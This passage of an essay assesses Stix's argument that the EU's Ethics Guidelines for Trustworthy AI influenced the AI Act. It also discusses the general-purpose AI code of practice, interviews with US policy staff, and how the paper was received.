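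More recent work shows that companies still need governments to act. In *Trust and transparency in AI*, Mccormack and Huyskes (2026) interviewed 15 industry professionals about assessing trustworthy AI and found that one problem was unclear regulatory requirements, which a company can't fix with a better checklist. In October 2025 LIST, a Luxembourg research institute, presented a tool for setting up assessments in line with the AI Act. According to LIST's *Tools and Results for Trustworthy AI*, the tool was for companies assessing their own systems and for the authorities that run regulatory sandboxes, in which companies try out AI systems under official supervision. It gives companies and authorities a common method for checking a system against the law, but others still have to write that law.

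## Whether the procedure works and how the paper was received

Stix does not set out her reasoning as a formal argument, but it comes down to five claims:

1. Most AI ethics principles left little trace in government policy.
2. The Ethics Guidelines did leave one.
3. The group that wrote them had a diverse membership, took feedback during and after drafting, and supplied tools.
4. These features helped the guidelines to influence policy.
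5. Other drafting groups can copy them and expect a similar benefit.

She is tentative about the last two. Stix calls her framework "preliminary" and a "prototype", and says only that the features of the case "appear particularly promising". She is more confident that the guidelines had influence, and says they shaped the plans for a law on AI and the political agenda of Ursula von der Leyen, who became president of the European Commission in 2019. But in the notice introducing the paper on the European AI Alliance's website, she claims that the guidelines "arguably" affected policy more than many similar documents.

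### From the Ethics Guidelines to the AI Act

Stix's main evidence of influence is the Commission's White Paper on AI of February 2020. She describes it as an initial proposal for a legislative framework, though it was a consultation document about what a law might contain. In it, the Commission endorsed the seven requirements but listed fewer possible duties for high-risk systems. These covered training data, record-keeping, information for users, robustness and accuracy, and human oversight, with special rules for remote biometric identification. None covered societal and environmental well-being.

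Better evidence appeared in April 2021, two months after the paper, when the Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission wrote in the explanatory memorandum that the minimum requirements for high-risk systems derived from the expert group's guidelines. Few advisory groups are acknowledged so clearly. Stix was right that the guidelines had influenced the legislation.

Some of the seven requirements fared much better than others. In *From Trustworthy Principles to a Trustworthy Development Process*, Hohma and Lütge (2023) sorted measures for carrying them out into binding and non-binding ones. The binding measures were risk management, human oversight, data testing and record-keeping. The non-binding ones included participatory development, diverse teams, staff training and impact assessments. The final AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, divides the requirements in a broadly similar way.

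| Requirement | Duties for high-risk systems | Left mainly to recitals, voluntary codes or other laws |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | A person must be able to supervise the system, override it and stop it | Respect for human agency beyond oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity | Little |
| Privacy and data governance | Quality and suitability of training and test data | Most privacy rules, which are in the EU's data protection law |
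| Transparency | Logs, instructions for the organisation using the system, notice to people subject to its decisions | Little |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in the data, accessibility for disabled people | Diverse development teams, participation by affected people |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Some users must assess the effects on fundamental rights | Environmental sustainability, wider social effects |
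| Accountability | Technical documentation, quality management, conformity assessment | Outside audits of many systems, whose providers may assess themselves |

In 2023 the European Parliament tried to go further by requiring everyone covered by the law to make their best efforts to follow six general principles, which it took almost unchanged from the guidelines. The final text instead lists all seven principles from the guidelines in a recital, which explains the purpose of a law but imposes no duties. The recital recommends them as a basis for voluntary codes of conduct.

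Environmental protection fared worst. The *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022) summarised research on gaps in the EU's approach, including its lack of any reference to the greenhouse gas emissions from training AI models. The final Act does require providers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, but not to reduce it.

Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in *Uncovering AI Governance Themes in EU Policies using BERTopic and Thematic Analysis*, which compared eight EU documents from 2019 to 2025. A legal researcher coded two of them by hand and found 52 themes in the Ethics Guidelines and 59 in the AI Act, many of which overlapped. The team then used software to find clusters of related words in all eight documents and interpreted the clusters. They found a shift from ethical aspirations to legal enforcement, and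 less attention to environmental impact and the future of work.

In their comparison, all four documents from before the Act came from the expert group, while the later ones are the Act itself and Commission texts. Some of the shift may therefore simply reflect the difference between advisers and legislators. The Commission's own statement is much better evidence of influence than shared themes, which don't prove it because any two documents about risky AI are likely to mention data, bias and safety.

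Stix's principle about human agency shows how much the legislators had to add. The Ethics Guidelines warned about AI systems that manipulate people in ways they may not notice. The AI Act prohibits subliminal, manipulative and deceptive techniques, but only if they materially distort someone's behaviour and cause, or are reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It also requires chatbots to make clear that they are AI systems, and people who publish deepfakes to disclose that the content is artificial. A less obtrusive disclosure is enough for satire. A company that breaks these disclosure rules can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover.

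Most of the duties in the table do not apply yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 or, for AI in products that already had their own safety laws, in August 2027. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). So far, the guidelines have changed the text of a law and probably how companies that expect to be subject to it are preparing. It is too early to tell whether they have made high-risk systems safer.

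### Whether the drafting process explains the influence

The Commission's position could account for much of this influence. It created the expert group, and it alone can initiate EU legislation, as Weichert, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Perceptions of AI Ethics Policies Among Scientists and Engineers in Policy-Related Roles*. In early 2020, an official who needed a list of requirements for AI could use one the Commission had already commissioned and published.

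The Commission was also short of time. Before taking office, von der Leyen had promised to propose AI legislation in her first 100 days, and the Commission managed only a White Paper in that time. Stix writes that the guidelines were arguably "among the chief documents available" for the proposal. If so, the guidelines might have had the same influence even if the experts had met in private and published no draft.

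In a later paper, *Foundations for the Future*, Stix (2021) observes that the AI Act came from the same institution that had supported the guidelines. She considers this good for continuity, but thinks that a body developing policy should have some political independence, so that its suggestions are "not only wanted but also needed". She does not apply this observation to her earlier argument, where the shared institution would have been a rival explanation for the guidelines' success.

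The case is also hard to generalise from because Stix chose it for its influence. To show that diversity, feedback and tools explain that influence, she would need to know how common they were among documents that had none. She doesn't ask, for instance, whether the Australian and New Zealand documents affected policy more than those whose drafters took no comments. The US Department of Defense's adoption of its advisory board's principles is a second success, but she doesn't examine how the board worked. In both successes, the institution had asked for the advice and had the power to act on it.

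Some of the documents that had little influence may never have been meant to have any. Weichert and colleagues cite Daniel Schiff and others' review of 88 AI ethics documents from 2016 to 2019. Besides social responsibility, the reviewers identified motives such as attracting investment, planning within an organisation, improving a reputation, heading off regulation and looking like a leader internationally. A government that publishes principles to attract investors may be satisfied when no law follows, and a better drafting procedure would not change that.

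The landscape assessment, which Stix did not draw from the European case, has even less support. Her evidence for it is the failure of New York's task force, which did not have one, but a single failure does not show that an assessment would have led to success.

But New York also shows that a powerful sponsor is not enough. The city appointed the task force and could have acted on its advice, yet little came of it. The city may have been less receptive than the Commission was because its task force was supposed to recommend controls on the city's own agencies, while the Commission was planning rules mostly for others.

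The best argument for Stix's procedure comes from the Commission's 2021 memorandum, where the Commission mentioned the pilot of the assessment list as part of its case that careful companies were already familiar with the proposed requirements and could meet them. This is how Stix's third pathway should work. The pilot was only partial evidence of feasibility, because the organisations had tried out a voluntary questionnaire rather than legal duties with penalties, but a list of principles alone would not have given the Commission that evidence.

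It also seems fair to judge Stix's proposals as advice. Consulting people and testing a checklist take little effort compared with drafting a law that doesn't work, so a government could reasonably do both without proof that they increase a document's influence. Finding out whether they do would require comparing many documents. Researchers could start with the 88 in Schiff's review and record which groups consulted outsiders or tested their recommendations, and which had a sponsor able to legislate. They could then look for each document's effects in later laws and budgets.

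### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

A later European process had more of the features Stix recommends than the one that produced the Ethics Guidelines. The AI Act required a code of practice for companies that provide general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots. The Commission's AI Office asked for written submissions in the summer of 2024, before drafting began. Nearly 1,000 participants then joined the process, in which independent experts led four working groups. The experts produced drafts in November, December and March, and the final code came out on 10 July 2025, more than two months after the Act's deadline. It has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

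The expert group had published only one draft of the Ethics Guidelines, so participants in the code had more opportunities to see whether their comments had changed anything. But they did not all have the same access, and campaigners complained about the separate workshops for model developers.

Consultation did not preserve every concern that civil society groups cared about. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks that companies had to treat as systemic, meaning serious enough to affect society as a whole. The final version dropped it and lists four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The last also grew out of the concern about human agency. It covers the use of a model to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers, but not a chatbot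 that talks one customer into an unnecessary purchase.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral quickly signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. But the companies had a reason to sign that was unrelated to how the experts had drafted it. Their legal duties under the AI Act began on 2 August 2025, and following the code was a convenient way to show compliance, so a company that disliked every draft might still have signed.

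The comparison therefore doesn't show that more consultation leads to more influence, since a law backed only the code and not the guidelines. If anything, it suggests that someone who wants a document to have an effect should think first about what will happen to it once it is finished. Similarly, one expert in *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey on the future of European AI governance, thought citizen participation important, but thought it even more important to define the mechanisms it would feed into. Several others praised participation in their written answers, although it came last when the experts rated their priorities.

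### What people in policy jobs know about principles

If principles influence policy, people who work on AI policy might be expected to know some of them. Weichert and colleagues interviewed 15 scientists and engineers who had moved into policy-related work in the US public and nonprofit sectors, and asked which current efforts to make AI ethical they knew of. The researchers recruited the interviewees through a science policy fellowship's alumni network and personal referrals.

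Thirteen were generally familiar with such efforts, but only nine named a specific document or initiative. They named 21, 14 of which came up only once, and one interviewee accounted for 10 of them. The White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights had five mentions, the AI Act and the risk management framework of the US standards institute NIST had four each, and the OECD's principles had two. Nobody named the Ethics Guidelines. One interviewee, who worked at NIST, hoped the institute would develop a framework for thinking about AI, apparently unaware that it had already published one.

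This is weak evidence about the Ethics Guidelines. All the interviewees worked in the United States, the interviews took place before October 2023, and a question about current efforts would not naturally prompt anyone to mention a European document from 2019. The interviewees could also have encountered the guidelines' ideas through the AI Act without knowing it. Weichert and colleagues suggest that American experts care more about the rules other countries adopt than about how those countries arrived at them. If that is right, a successful set of principles may become less visible once rules are based on it, and counting how many officials remember it would underestimate its influence.

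The NIST employee's answer is more worrying for Stix's approach, because even a good toolbox can't help officials who haven't heard of it. The Blueprint had been out for a year at most, but several of the people who mentioned it complained about its limitations and already wanted a new document that would turn it into working policy.

### Reception and Stix's later work

Hohma and Lütge, for example, cite Stix's paper as one of 87 references. They address a similar problem from the developer's side, turning principles into obligations, obligations into measures, and measures into a process for developing AI. Stix's paper is part of the background to their work, but they do not organise their account around her three pathways or test her procedure.

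Weichert and colleagues write about closely related questions without mentioning the paper. Heuser, Steil and Salloch (2025) do not mention it either in *AI Ethics beyond Principles*, although they published in the same journal and share Stix's view that it is often unclear whom a set of principles addresses. They write about healthcare and propose training the judgement of developers and doctors, because no principle contains the rules for its own application. Their argument is about AI principles in general and is not a reply to Stix.

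The paper seems to have had a fairly quiet reception, perhaps partly because of its timing. It came out in February 2021, and by late April people interested in European AI policy had a draft law to debate. The draft's definitions, penalties and exemptions mattered more to most of them than how to write the next set of principles.

Stix's own interests moved in the same direction. Stix (2022), in *The ghost of AI governance past, present and future*, a chapter in an Oxford handbook, follows EU policy from the European Parliament's work on robotics to the proposed AI Act, then considers standards and a possible European AI agency. The chapter is not mainly about drafting principles.

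*Foundations for the Future* appeared seven months after the paper on Actionable Principles but does not cite it or build on its three pathways. In it, Stix asks what kinds of institution governments will need for AI and describes four. A coordinator would bring separate efforts together, an analyser would collect information and find gaps, a developer would write policy proposals, and an investigator would check whether companies and governments followed the rules. She also discusses which countries should belong to such an institution and what staff and computing power it would need.

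Although Stix does not make the connection, these institutions would help with several problems that her earlier procedure left unsolved. She suggests that a coordinator could work on making existing ethics guidelines more practical, which would mean someone maintained a published document after its authors had finished their work. The developer would write the detailed proposals that a toolbox for engineers does not contain. She also notes that an investigator limited to public information, or to whatever the organisation under investigation chooses to share, will achieve much less than one with a legal right to see internal documents. New York's task force had no such right.
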